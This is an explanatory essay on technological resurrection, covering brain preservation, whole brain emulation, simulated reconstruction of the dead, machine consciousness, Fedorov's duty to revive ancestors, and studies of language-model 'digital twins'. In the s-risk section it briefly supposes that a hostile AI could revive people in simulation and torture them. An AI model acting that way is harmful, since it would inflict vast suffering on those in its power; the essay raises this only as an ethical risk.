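# Digital afterlives, technological resurrection and simulated hells

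## What would it mean to bring back the dead by technology?

Technological resurrection means bringing a dead person back by science and engineering, without divine action. Nobody can do it yet. The proposals range from keeping a corpse's brain in liquid nitrogen to re-running human history on a computer. Many come from transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to escape the limits of human biology, including death.

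Suppose a rich civilisation some centuries from now wants to bring back a woman who died in 1900. She left a bundle of letters that preserve her turns of phrase, a single photograph of her face, and descendants who carry pieces of her genome. Her bones may hold the rest of her genome. But her brain, which held her memories, rotted soon after she was buried.

### Three routes

In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, the life-extension advocates Turchin and Chernyakov try to list every method that does not contradict current science. Their list includes time travel and help from aliens, but its main entries each follow one of three routes.

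Preservation keeps the brain itself, by cold or chemical fixation, so that doctors can later repair it or machines can scan it. Someone has to preserve the brain soon after death, it has to stay intact in storage, and someone has to develop tools that work at the scale of single cells or below. Turchin and Chernyakov think that the first superintelligent AI, with the resources of one planet, could revive people stored this way. The woman of 1900 died before preservation was available.

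Reconstruction rebuilds a person from the traces she left, without using her brain. A program might extrapolate from her letters, though letters alone are limited evidence. More ambitiously, it might run a resurrection simulation, which simulates past human history in order to recover the minds of those who lived in it. The machine would start from her DNA and the conditions of her childhood, let her grow up, and correct the simulation wherever her life departed from the record. This takes far more computing than reading a stored brain, and Turchin and Chernyakov assign the task to a civilisation that captures a large part of the Sun's energy. They also concede that uncertainty about the past grows exponentially with distance in time, so the method fails beyond some date. The best candidates are people who died recently and left a large internet footprint.

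The remaining route is to generate every possible person, which would include her even if nobody knew who she was. The writer Paul Almond imagined a computer that fills a blank brain-scan file with random digits from a quantum device. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of reality, so some branch would contain her exact mind. Each branch runs only one mind, so the method needs little computing power. But her descendants would almost certainly see gibberish in their own branch. The physicist Frank Tipler's version generates everybody by brute force at the end of the universe, which Turchin and Chernyakov say would take more computing power than the visible universe can supply.

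The more powerful routes depend on less likely futures, so Turchin and Chernyakov give cryonics (preservation by cold) the best chance and reconstruction the next best, and call the rest more hypothetical. Every route also requires that science advance a great deal, that the new technologies not destroy civilisation first, and that the people of the future want the dead back. The last condition is far from certain because, as Turchin and Chernyakov acknowledge, some utilitarians would rather create new people who are better suited to happiness. These conditions support the claim in their abstract that some form of resurrection is "plausible" if technology develops on a large scale, but not the claim in their highlights that it is "inevitable".

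The idea has a short history. Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian philosopher who wanted science to raise humanity's ancestors, died in 1903. Robert Ettinger's book launched cryonics in 1964. The roboticist Hans Moravec published his case for minds in machines in 1988, and Tipler published his book on immortality in 1994. By 2011 the inventor Ray Kurzweil was talking about rebuilding people from their traces, and Turchin began publishing papers on the subject in 2018.

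### When is a person dead?

Bringing back the dead sounds like a contradiction to many people, since death is supposed to be permanent. Advocates of preservation answer that doctors have never used the word so strictly. Turchin and Chernyakov point out that the medical notion is circular: attempts to save a patient are futile because he is dead, and he is dead because the attempts are futile. Who counts as dead therefore changes with the available treatments. *Defining Death*, a page on a brain-preservation website, gives cardiopulmonary resuscitation and artificial respiration as examples. A stopped heart was once enough to declare someone dead, but doctors may now treat it as an emergency.

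The cryonics writer Thomas Donaldson argued in *Prospects of a Cure for "Death"* (1990) that "death" is a label for a collection of conditions that the medicine of a given era cannot treat, and that patients who count as dead in one era may not in another.

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and supporter of cryonics, wanted a criterion of death that would not change as technology improved. In *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), he proposed what people now call information-theoretic death. By this criterion, a person is dead only when the brain structures that encode memory and personality are so damaged that nobody could recover the memories and personality, even in principle. Merkle compares this to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. It stops working at once, but the pattern on its disk survives, and with enough effort an engineer could restore the machine with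 its contents intact. Burning the disk and stirring the ashes would destroy the contents beyond recovery, and Merkle treats cremation as the clear human equivalent.

Merkle's later page *Information-Theoretic Death* distinguishes this kind of death from legal and clinical death. A sailor alive on a desert island may be legally dead, and a patient who has refused resuscitation may be clinically and legally dead while doctors could still revive him. Neither has lost the information. Merkle also thinks that people whose hearts stop keep it for some hours. The longer version of his paper, published in *Cryonics* magazine in 1994, cites laboratories that obtained working tissue from human brains up to 24 hours after death. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that anyone could read a memory out of the tissue.

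No instrument can measure whether someone meets Merkle's criterion, because it is a claim about what every future technology could or could not do. Merkle accepts that it rests on present physics, and that even information-theoretic death would be reversible if some kinds of time travel proved possible. The criterion also depends heavily on how "in principle" is read. Turchin and Chernyakov say that the universe never loses information at the basic physical level. Taken literally, that would mean nobody has ever died in Merkle's sense, even people who were cremated, but Merkle plainly means something more practical.

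By his standard, the woman of 1900 is dead. Anyone who still hopes to bring her back must believe that enough of her survives outside her brain, or that a good enough approximation would count as her.

### Emulation

Turchin and Chernyakov expect nearly all routes to technological resurrection to end with a mind running as software, even if a new biological body follows later. Such software is called an emulation. The standard account, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), describes scanning a particular brain in detail and building a model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

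Their distinction between simulating and emulating is a precise one. Describe a brain by its state x(t) at time t, a rule f that takes the current state and the inputs I to the next state, and a rule g that turns the state into outputs:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model of the brain has its own state X and update rule F. It simulates the brain if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as the brain's f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that it produces its outputs by the same internal process. Brains are probably chaotic, so tiny differences would grow and no copy could track the original for ever. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error stay below the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the person might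 have done.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) considers a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can pick up the writer's style and opinions, but when asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it. A model of the woman built from her letters alone would have the same defect, even if its replies moved her descendants.

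The argument that brain emulation is possible starts from the physical Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) can compute whatever a physical system computes. If brain activity is a computation in this sense, a computer could carry it out. Sandberg and Bostrom add that this does not establish whether emulation is practical. They also argue that builders could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, if they had a complete list of its parts and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours.

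Nobody has such a list for a human being. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked 104 of the piece's roughly 16,000 cells. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation would need, either. Neurons and synapses may be enough, or it may also need hormones, supporting cells and individual molecules.

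Work on fruit flies is much further along. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the adult fly's brain, and in 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have joined an emulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model came from an earlier paper, and the company had not released the link to the body, which was the new part. By September 2026, virtual flies playing video games had spread widely online. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined how they worked and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody has uploaded a fly. The wiring diagram records how many synapses join two neurons, but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of each cell. The 2024 brain model gave every neuron the same settings and scaled every connection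 by a single constant, which its makers found by trial and error. It is impressive that such a crude model produces any recognisable behaviour, but it is still a long way from one particular fly, let alone the woman.

### Could a program be conscious?

Suppose that the civilisation somehow succeeds, and an emulation of her asks after her children. The emulation may have experiences, or it may only be a machine producing the right words. Turchin and Chernyakov explicitly assume that if a computer carries out the same computational processes as a person's brain, the same subjective experience will appear. This assumption rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states, regardless of the material that produces it.

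Merkle quotes Moravec and the philosopher Paul Churchland in support. Moravec held that a person is a pattern and a process, and that if the process goes on, "the rest is mere jelly". Churchland wrote that if machines come to reproduce all our internal cognitive activity, denying that they are persons would be a new form of racism. His condition requires reproducing the inner workings down to the last computational detail, so it does not support counting a chatbot as a person merely because it sounds like the deceased.

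The best-known opponent is the philosopher John Searle. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. People outside think he is fluent, but he understands none of the messages. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about something. His examples were the language programs of the day, but he extended the argument to any Turing-machine simulation of human mental phenomena, which includes brain emulation. He thought that brains cause minds biologically, and he did not believe in souls. According to SIUE's lecture notes, *Searle*, he held that anything else that causes a mind must duplicate the brain's specific causal powers.

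A common argument against conscious simulations is that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. In *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI consciousness*, the blogger davidpreichert grants that a simulation need not have every property of what it simulates, and reads the neuroscientist Anil Seth as claiming only that. This does not show that consciousness is one of the missing properties. A simulated rainstorm lacks wetness, but a simulated calculator really adds. The rainstorm analogy cannot settle the dispute, which is over whether consciousness is more like wetness or arithmetic.

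Sandberg and Bostrom's definition does not answer the question either. Their emulation has the same causal organisation as the brain, meaning that its states follow one another by the same rule. Searle required the same causal powers, which silicon running a relabelled version of that rule need not have. No behavioural test could settle the disagreement, because both sides expect a perfect emulation to behave exactly as she did.

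If Searle is right that running a program isn't enough to produce a mind, there is no digital afterlife. A billion people revived on a server would all be imitations, however convincing their families found them. There is no digital hell either, since a program that screams without feeling anything is not a victim. The objection doesn't apply to biological revival, because doctors who repaired a preserved brain would still have a living brain. Turchin and Chernyakov suggest that if experience needs real neurons, engineers could grow new ones and set them to match the old. A cruel enough civilisation could presumably torment people revived that way, though it would have to keep each of them alive in a body.

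### Why the same machine could be a heaven or a hell

If consciousness carries over to software, whoever controls the hardware controls everything the revived person can experience. A well-meaning operator could cure her illnesses, reunite her with people she loved and keep backups against accidents, but the same control could be used to torture her. Human torturers have always been limited because their victims faint, die or sometimes escape. An emulated person need not do any of these, and the operator could also copy her. A million copies, each held for ten thousand years of experienced time, would endure ten billion person-years, more than the world's current population lives through in a year.

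Numbers like these are why the subject belongs to the study of s-risks, or suffering risks, which involve suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Turchin wants to bring back the dead, but his paper on resurrection simulations, *You Only Live Twice*, lists as one ethical problem that a hostile AI could use such a simulation to return people to life and then torture them.

An s-risk can arise without malice. Turchin also applies the term to Almond's random generator, because there are far more ways to get a mind slightly wrong than to get it right. Even a name stored as n bits has n misspellings that differ by one bit, and many more that differ by two. A machine that made every possible version of the woman would make her once, along with vast numbers of damaged near-copies, and Turchin expects suffering to be the most probable result.

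Some of this worry has already come up about virtual fruit flies. When they spread online in September 2026, Mineault found a Reddit user who suggested that people were torturing the fly. Mineault answered that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

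## Do the living owe the dead a resurrection?

The dead will be brought back only if people in the future want to do it, and the Russian librarian Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) thought those people would have no right to refuse. He argued that people owe their lives to their parents, so once their parents have died, they must use science to give life back to them. He called this "the common task", which everybody alive would work on together until everybody who had ever died was alive again.

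Fedorov was the illegitimate son of a prince and worked for 25 years in the library of Moscow's Rumiantsev Museum. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*, Dostoevsky and Tolstoy praised him highly, and after his death his publisher gave the collected works away free, in keeping with their Christian spirit. George Young (2012), in *Russian Cosmists*, finds Fedorov and his successors fascinating and inspiring, but wouldn't ask his friends to live by their ideas, and admits that some would call them "kooky".

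### The common task

Fedorov regarded nature as a blind force that feeds and kills people without intending either. His main essay begins with the Russian famine of 1891. He had read that Americans were firing explosives into the sky to make rain, and he concluded that armies could fight drought instead of each other. He saw death as the same kind of problem on a larger scale. In *What Was Man Created For?* (1990), an English selection of his writings, he blames death on human "infantilism", meaning that people are not yet mature enough to support one another and restore life.

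Fedorov thought that if people took their love for their dead parents seriously, they would conclude that they must build a machine to revive them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that someone you love is irreplaceable in a way that a citizen or a comrade is not. Even a memory of your dead father can't replace him. Fedorov also counted pride in one's forefathers as a vice, because it treats them as ornaments for the living. He thought that loving them means being sad that they are dead, and therefore wanting them literally brought back to life.

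Russian has two words for resurrection, *voskresenie* and *voskreshenie*, which Medzibrodszky translates as passive and active resurrection. The first is the resurrection that believers wait for God to bring about, and the second is the work of raising somebody else. Fedorov put the second at the centre of Christianity. Dobieszewski explains that Fedorov saw the raising of Lazarus, whom Jesus called out of the tomb, as an example for people to follow. Christ's own resurrection could not serve as one, because it was as far beyond human powers as creating the world from nothing.

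Fedorov had only a rough idea of the method. Scientists would gather the scattered particles of the dead and put them back together. Each generation would restore its parents, who would then help restore theirs. Some of the particles might have left the Earth, so the search would have to extend into space. The risen would also need somewhere to live, and he wanted them to settle other planets. People would stop having children, because the energy that now goes into reproduction would go into resurrection.

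A reviver would need to know how a dead person's atoms were arranged, so gathering them would not be enough. Atoms of the same kind are interchangeable, and a living body replaces many of its own atoms anyway. No one could learn about the childhood of the woman who died in 1900 from a jar containing every carbon atom in her body. Fedorov partly saw this, since he hoped, without evidence, that particles would carry traces of the bodies they had belonged to.

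The duty doesn't depend on his chemistry, though. His moral argument would apply just as well if preserved brains or historical records turned out to hold the arrangement. He also answered sceptics politically, complaining that educated people treated the impossibility of paradise as a dogma while leaving crop failure, disease and death to a few specialists. He thought the uneducated should insist that the learned become a temporary task force for the Kingdom of God.

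### Progress and hell

Fedorov hated the usual idea of progress. He thought a generation that prides itself on living better than its parents makes itself their judge and steps over their bodies. Socialists who promised justice to future workers had the same problem, because the workers who died before it came would never see it. He wrote that progress is hell, and that the truly human task is to lead its victims out.

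He believed in the other hell too. He objected to a salvation in which sinners suffer for ever while the righteous spend eternity contemplating their torments, and he preferred one that included everybody. He thought everybody would be saved if people united in the common task. If they refused, God would raise the dead without them, save only the elect and punish the rest eternally, and he wrote that he believed this "literally".

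On Fedorov's account, neglecting the duty to resurrect the dead would leave most of humanity in hell. Readers who don't share his Christianity have no reason to accept this threat. For them, the argument depends on whether the debt to the dead is enough by itself to justify the duty.

Many Christians rejected the project as well. The theologian Georges Florovsky was among Fedorov's harshest critics, while some materialists were kinder. The philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, who admired Fedorov, raised the most practical objection. He wrote in a letter that physical resurrection can't be the goal by itself, because raising people who still want to devour one another would mean raising humanity at the stage of cannibalism. Fedorov could reply that centuries of cooperation would have cured the revivers of this desire, but most of the revived would have taken no part in the work before they were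 raised.

### Fedorov's heirs

Later writers grouped Fedorov with several others as the Russian cosmists, who wanted humanity to take charge of its own evolution and spread into the universe. *Russian Cosmism* (Gacheva, 2019) includes the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky among them. Tsiolkovsky was a poor, nearly deaf teenager in Moscow when Fedorov guided his reading, and he later worked out much of the basic theory of space travel.

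Tsiolkovsky kept Fedorov's goal of settling space but largely dropped the debt to the dead. He thought that every atom could feel when it belonged to a living body, and that the time between such bodies passed unnoticed. He concluded that death was no great loss, because a person's atoms would feel again in some happier creature. This would not bring back particular people, such as one's own father, as Fedorov wanted.

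The Biocosmists, a small group of poets and anarchists in the first years of Soviet rule, kept Fedorov's goal of resurrecting the dead but abandoned his belief in God. Their leader, Alexander Svyatogor, announced that every person had a right to exist for ever and to move freely through space. The Biocosmists wanted to end death first and then bring back the dead. Like Fedorov, they thought that a revolution which liberated only the living had left most of its work undone. But they argued from individual rights rather than, as Fedorov did, from children's duty to their parents.

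Fedorov's heirs today include supporters of cryonics. R. Michael Perry, who co-wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Fedorov, lists an address at Alcor, an American cryonics organisation. Religious transhumanists are closer heirs. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Nikolay Fyodorov* calls Fedorov "a foundational figure" for understanding the religious side of transhumanism, and quotes his teaching that everyone should think of himself as "a son of all the deceased fathers". Mormons already trace their ancestors in order to baptise them by proxy, so resurrection by engineering extends a duty to the dead that they already accept.

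The Latecomer's *Uncommon Tasks*, an essay on cosmism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority), observes that Christianity settled long ago how history ends, so it can be flexible about how history gets there. This fits Fedorov well, since he kept the resurrection of the dead but gave the task to humans instead of God. Unlike most longtermists, he also expected the far future to use its wealth for the dead.

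### Is past suffering closed?

A secular version of the duty starts from injustice. In 1937 Stalin's police shot Nikolai Setnitsky, one of Fedorov's followers. If he had survived in a prison camp, a later government would have owed him his freedom and some compensation. Because he was killed, it could clear his name and help his family, but it could give nothing to him. On the usual view, the duty to Setnitsky lapses because nobody can fulfil it. If someone could revive him, that reason would no longer apply. So the duty to remedy a past injustice lasts for as long as anyone can still help its victims, and a new technology could restore duties that everybody had thought were over.

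The German philosophers Walter Benjamin and Max Horkheimer argued over a similar question in 1937. Benjamin had written that historians should not treat the past as finished. In a letter that March, Horkheimer replied that past injustice has happened and is complete, and that "the slain are really slain." He wrote that anyone who seriously thinks otherwise must believe in the Last Judgement. He added that the joys of the past are gone but its horrors are beyond repair, and that death seals a person's unhappiness more firmly than their happiness.

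Benjamin copied the letter into the notes for his unfinished *Arcades Project* and wrote a reply underneath. He said that history is a form of remembrance as well as a science, and that remembrance can turn completed suffering into something incomplete. He admitted that this was theology. In his last essay, written in 1940, he held that past generations have a claim on the present, which has been given a "weak" messianic power to answer it.

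Horkheimer has the stronger argument about remembrance. Remembering a murdered man can change what the living do and stop his killers from writing the history, but it gives him nothing. Fedorov would have agreed, since he thought that a memory of one's father was no substitute for the father. Horkheimer's position, however, combines a claim about time, that the past can't be changed, with a claim about medicine, that the dead can't be revived. Reviving Setnitsky wouldn't undo his shooting, but if he could later live the years he lost, that part of the injustice could be repaired without a Last Judgement.

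Someone must also owe the debt, and the men who shot him are dead too. One answer is that later generations owe something because they enjoy what earlier ones suffered to build. In the 1970s the sociologist Christian Lenhardt pressed this point against socialists who hoped for a just society. He argued that its members would owe their happiness to people they could never repay, so they could hardly enjoy it with a clear conscience. Fedorov had made the same complaint about progress, but on religious grounds. The argument works better for miners and serfs, who contributed to what the living now enjoy, than for an infant who died in a plague and contributed nothing, though her death is just as sad.

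In *Spectral Dilemma* (2008), the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux writes about people who died so terribly that the living can't come to terms with their deaths. A believer can hope for justice for them, but has to worship a God who let them die that way. An atheist rejects that God, but also gives up all hope for the dead. Meillassoux thinks both positions lead to despair, and he proposes that God does not exist now but might exist later. Such a God could raise the dead and would not be to blame for the horrors that came before.

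Meillassoux's argument that the dead could rise depends on his theory of nature. He holds that the laws of physics have no ultimate reason, so they could change at any moment, also for no reason. A world in which the dead rise is therefore possible. He also argues that nobody can call it improbable, because probabilities need a complete set of possible cases and no complete set of possible worlds exists. But this reasoning supports every other fantasy equally well. Laws that can change without a reason might produce a torturer as easily as a just God. Meillassoux may have shown that hope for the dead is not a contradiction, but he gives nobody a reason to expect their resurrection and, unlike Fedorov, no work to do towards it.

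### Can anybody help or harm the dead?

All of these arguments assume that the dead can still be owed something. Epicurus denied this in the third century BC. He argued that death cannot harm us while we are alive, because it has not happened yet, or afterwards, because we no longer exist. If he is right, leaving the woman of 1900 dead harms no one.

The usual reply, given by Thomas Nagel in *Death* (1970), is that death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had. This harm doesn't require an unpleasant experience, just as a man whose friends betray him behind his back is worse off even if he never finds out. Nagel says the person who used to be alive is the one who suffers the loss. George Pitcher argues similarly in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) that events after a woman's death can bear on the interests she had when she was alive and had plans,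 though they can't affect her corpse.

If a revived person really is the one who died, she is there to benefit from resurrection and can say whether she is glad of it. It is harder to explain how people who are never revived could be harmed by being left dead. On Nagel's account, death is bad for a person because of the life she misses. If the technology exists and nobody uses it to revive her, she goes on missing a life she could have had. That looks like a loss to her, provided that the life would be good and she would want it.

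Epicurus can still reject all this, but if death harms nobody, it is hard to explain what a doctor does for a patient by saving his life, beyond sparing him some pain. Few people who object to reviving the dead would accept that saving a patient's life does him no other good.

### Rescue or creation?

Even if revival would benefit her, that alone doesn't make it a duty. Many philosophers think that people have strong reasons to save lives but little or no duty to create happy ones. Jan Narveson summed up the second claim in 1973 by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. A lifeguard who doesn't try to save a drowning swimmer wrongs the swimmer, but a couple who decide not to have a child wrong no one, because there is nobody who misses out.

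A patient whose preserved brain is intact looks much like the swimmer. He had a life and wanted to continue it, and someone could reach him in his tank. If Merkle's information-theoretic criterion is right, he isn't dead, and reviving him is medical treatment after an unusually long delay.

The woman of 1900 is a less clear case. She also had a life and a wish to continue it, which no merely possible person has. But only some bones and letters remain, so the operator would have to build a mind from scratch rather than repair hers. If the result is the same person, she has been rescued after a long gap. If it is only somebody who resembles her, the operator has created a new person with borrowed memories and has not fulfilled any duty to the dead woman. The duty therefore weakens as doubts about sameness grow. If there were only one chance in ten that the revived woman would be her, the attempt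 would probably create someone else instead of rescuing her.

### Why not make new, happier people?

Reviving people would use resources that could go to somebody else. As Turchin states the objection, recreating the dead by simulation would add to the world's suffering, consume a great deal, and produce badly adapted people who need expensive rehabilitation, so it would be more efficient to make new, healthy people. Suppose that settling the woman of 1900 into the distant future takes as many resources as creating three people who would each be as happy as she would. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of happiness and doesn't mind whose it is, should create the three.

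Turchin answers that no society works this way. Creating embryos and paying surrogate mothers would be much cheaper than looking after disabled and terminally ill people, yet societies look after them. This is a good point against total utilitarians. If they treat happy people as replaceable, their reasoning, taken strictly, applies to patients who are expensive to care for as well as to ancestors who are expensive to resurrect.

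A utilitarian can reply that abandoning patients would terrify everyone who might fall ill, whereas the dead can't be terrified. This is true, but the living expect to die, and a society that reliably revived its dead would relieve some of their fear. That benefit would mostly come from reviving people who died after the policy began, so it would give a civilisation little reason to revive people who died as long ago as 1900.

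The comparison with patients assumes that reviving the dead is a way of caring for existing people, which is what the critic denies. The assumption is reasonable for someone in a cryonics tank. But if a computer would rebuild someone from a few letters, Turchin first needs to show that the result would be the same person, and the comparison with patients doesn't show that.

Turchin's other reply appeals to Fedorov. People have strong bonds with particular parents, spouses, children and friends, and a happy new stranger wouldn't replace any of them. If the operator revives only one woman, she will be lonely, and she will owe her own dead relatives a resurrection. Once revived, they will owe the same to theirs. Turchin concludes by induction that everyone who ever lived should be brought back, and maybe the animals too.

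The start of this argument is persuasive. A widower who wants his wife back wants her in particular, and three happy strangers would not replace her. If he may spend his money on her medical treatment, it is hard to see why he may not spend it on her revival. The operator also has a reason to revive more than one person at a time, because someone revived alone may be lonely. The woman of 1900, for example, would probably ask for her children first.

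The induction is weaker because it needs the obligation to hold at every link. Some people had cruel parents and owe them nothing. Others barely knew their families, or would rather make new friends than look for an ancestor from the tenth century. Even if every link holds, this only creates a series of separate duties, one for each revived person. It doesn't follow that a stranger who controls the computers owes the entire species a resurrection. Fedorov could demand that because he thought of humanity as one family with one task. Turchin keeps the conclusion but supports it only with the bonds between particular people.

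The choice may also be less stark than the objection suggests. Demographers estimate that somewhat more than 100 billion people have ever been born, and a civilisation able to simulate its own history might have room for all of them and for many new people as well. It would then have to decide whom to serve first. Possible people lose nothing by waiting, if Narveson is right, and the dead in good storage lose little. The living would have a stronger claim than either because they can still be hurt.

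## Could past people be reconstructed from what they left behind?

To fulfil a duty to revive the woman of 1900, an operator would first have to work out who she was. Her brain is gone, so the operator would have to rely on her letters, photograph and bones. If many different women could have left the same evidence, the operator cannot tell which of them she was.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose a person could be described completely by 40 yes-or-no facts, such as whether she could swim or whether she ever forgave her sister. There would be 2^40 possible people, about a trillion. If the records settle 30 of those facts, the remaining ten leave 2^10 = 1,024 possible people who fit the records, and only one of them is her.

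An operator who picks a candidate at random will, on average, get five of the ten open facts wrong, and so 35 of the 40 facts right. The woman's descendants won't notice the mistakes, because every candidate agrees with every record. Each new independent fact halves the number of candidates, but a second letter that repeats the first doesn't reduce it.

A real mind holds far more than 40 bits. Turchin supposes 10^15 bytes, or 8 × 10^15 bits, so the chance of generating a particular mind at random would be one in 2^(8 × 10^15). (He writes the exponent as 10^15, which treats bytes as bits, but the chance is negligible either way.) By comparison, a person who speaks 15,000 words a day for seventy years says nearly 400 million words. At roughly ten bits a word, that is about four billion bits, or one two-millionth of Turchin's figure.

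This comparison makes the task look harder than it is, because the operator doesn't have to learn the woman's whole mind from her letters. Much of what is in her brain, such as the machinery for seeing and walking, is in everyone's, and she shared much of the rest with other people who spoke her language. The difficulty depends on how many bits are still unknown to someone who has both the records and a good general model of human brains.

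Turchin illustrates the difference with a man called Bob, who wants to recover his dead friend's name, John Smith. If Bob generates characters at random, he gets strings like "jYY2№@11", and his chance of getting the right name is less than one in 10^30. If he draws from typical human names instead, the chance rises to about one in 10^10. Knowing what names look like cuts the missing information from about 100 bits to about 33.

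Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for a mind. It may be far below 8 × 10^15, and some of the missing bits surely don't matter, such as those for a dream she had forgotten by morning. But the figure would have to be very small for an operator to expect to find her. If a million bits that mattered were still unknown, the number of candidate minds would have about 300,000 digits.

### Four ways to build a person

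The simplest method is to take a general model of a human mind and adjust it. The operator sets its sex, gives it the memories that the records mention, tests its behaviour, and repeats this until it matches the person's. Turchin expects the result to be a rough model, like a very advanced chatbot. Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi* describes a better version, called sideloading, in which the person is still alive and helps to calibrate the model. A living person can answer new questions, and each answer may rule out more candidates.

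In extrapolation, a program takes everything a person wrote, in order, and predicts what would come next, much as a language model continues a text. The method needs no model of the brain and comparatively little computing, but it needs a great deal of data. Turchin thinks it could even predict a person's stream of consciousness if enough of it were recorded, but people leave behind only the small part that they wrote down or said aloud.

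When there are few records, Turchin prefers to simulate the person's development from her DNA and early circumstances. *Resurrection is merely a technical challenge*, a half-joking blog post, describes how this might work for someone who used social media. If the simulated person chooses a different college from the original, the operator tweaks some parameters and runs that part again. If the simulated person eventually wrote the original's posts word for word, at the right times, that would be strong evidence of success.

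Correcting errors as they occur takes far less work than restarting the simulation each time. If the simulation had to match 30 independent yes-or-no facts by luck in a single run, it would need about a billion attempts. If the operator could save the simulation before each fact and retry only that step, about 60 attempts would be enough. Simulating a real life would be harder, because a mistake about the woman's childhood might not show until she wrote a letter at forty, and the operator would then have to go back decades.

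The post also mentions the risk of overfitting. An operator who keeps adjusting the simulation until it produces the woman's known letters may end up with someone quite unlike her. The operator could check for this by hiding some of the letters and seeing whether the simulation predicts them. This would catch a bad reconstruction, but it couldn't distinguish between two candidates who would both have written every surviving letter.

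The post cites as evidence stories of identical twins who were raised apart and turned out so alike that they gave their children the same names. People retell these stories because the similarities are striking, so the stories are weak evidence about twins in general. Even twins raised together have different memories, and DNA from the woman's bones would not reveal what she said at her mother's funeral.

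The most ambitious method simulates all of humanity together. Turchin argues that this is efficient, because a simulation of one life has to include hundreds or thousands of other people anyway, and discarding them would be wasteful. Records are also more informative when they constrain several minds at once. For example, if a town had a tower, everybody in the town knew about it, and somebody built it. The blog post suggests that a person's grandparents influenced her behaviour, so her social media posts might reveal something about them, and that the result of an old baseball game could help narrow down what the players' minds were like.

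Suppose ten yes-or-no facts are unknown about each of two sisters. Together they have 2^20 possible combinations, about a million. A record of a quarrel between them that provides five bits of information cuts that to 2^15, or about 33,000, even if it doesn't settle any single fact about either sister. But the record contributes only five bits, however it is analysed. Simulating everyone makes fuller use of the evidence but doesn't add to it. Turchin accepts that many people left almost no traces. His simulation would either fill their places with mindless characters or generate them at random.

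### What programs can do with living people

Researchers have tested how well language models imitate living people, whose own answers can be compared with the model's. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in questionnaires and played economic games for money, and two weeks later they answered the same questions again. For each participant, the researchers gave a language model some of this material and asked it to answer other questions as that person would.

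The original version of the study reported a relative accuracy of 85 percent on the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' lives and opinions. Relative accuracy is how often the model matched participants' answers, divided by how often participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey. In a later revision, Park and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Given both interviews and questionnaires, it matched participants' answers 72.8 percent of the time, while participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time, for a relative accuracy of about 92 percent.

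This is further from a copy than it sounds, because a program with no information about any individual can score 59.3 percent by always giving the sample's most common answer. The same division gives that program a relative accuracy of about 75 percent. The personal material made a real difference, but most of the score came from what people have in common.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions each. Digital twins, which are programs built from these answers, had done well at first, with a relative accuracy of 88 percent. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury goods to hiring algorithms, and compared 164 outcomes with the twins' predictions. They scored each twin by how close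 its answer came to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 0.833.

| What the program used | General Social Survey: same answer | 19 new studies: average closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.629 |
| Nothing about the individual | 59.3% (most common answer) | 0.734 |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.746 |
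| Detailed personal data | 72.8% | 0.748 |

In the new studies, 500 answers about a person were barely more useful than knowing her age, income, politics and a few similar facts. The digital twins did somewhat better at ranking people, such as by who felt more strongly about an issue. But the average correlation between twins and humans was only about 0.20, which accounts for roughly 4 percent of the variation between people. Changing the underlying model made little difference.

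One likely reason the two studies disagree is that Park and colleagues asked about matters close to what the participants had already discussed. In the economic games, personal data gave them no improvement either. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes another benchmark on which giving a chat model a persona did not improve its predictions about individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personality scores from their writing, and found that many models stayed close to what they would predict for people in general. Such a model can still have a low average error, because most people are fairly average. It does worst with unusual people, whose reconstructions most need the details.

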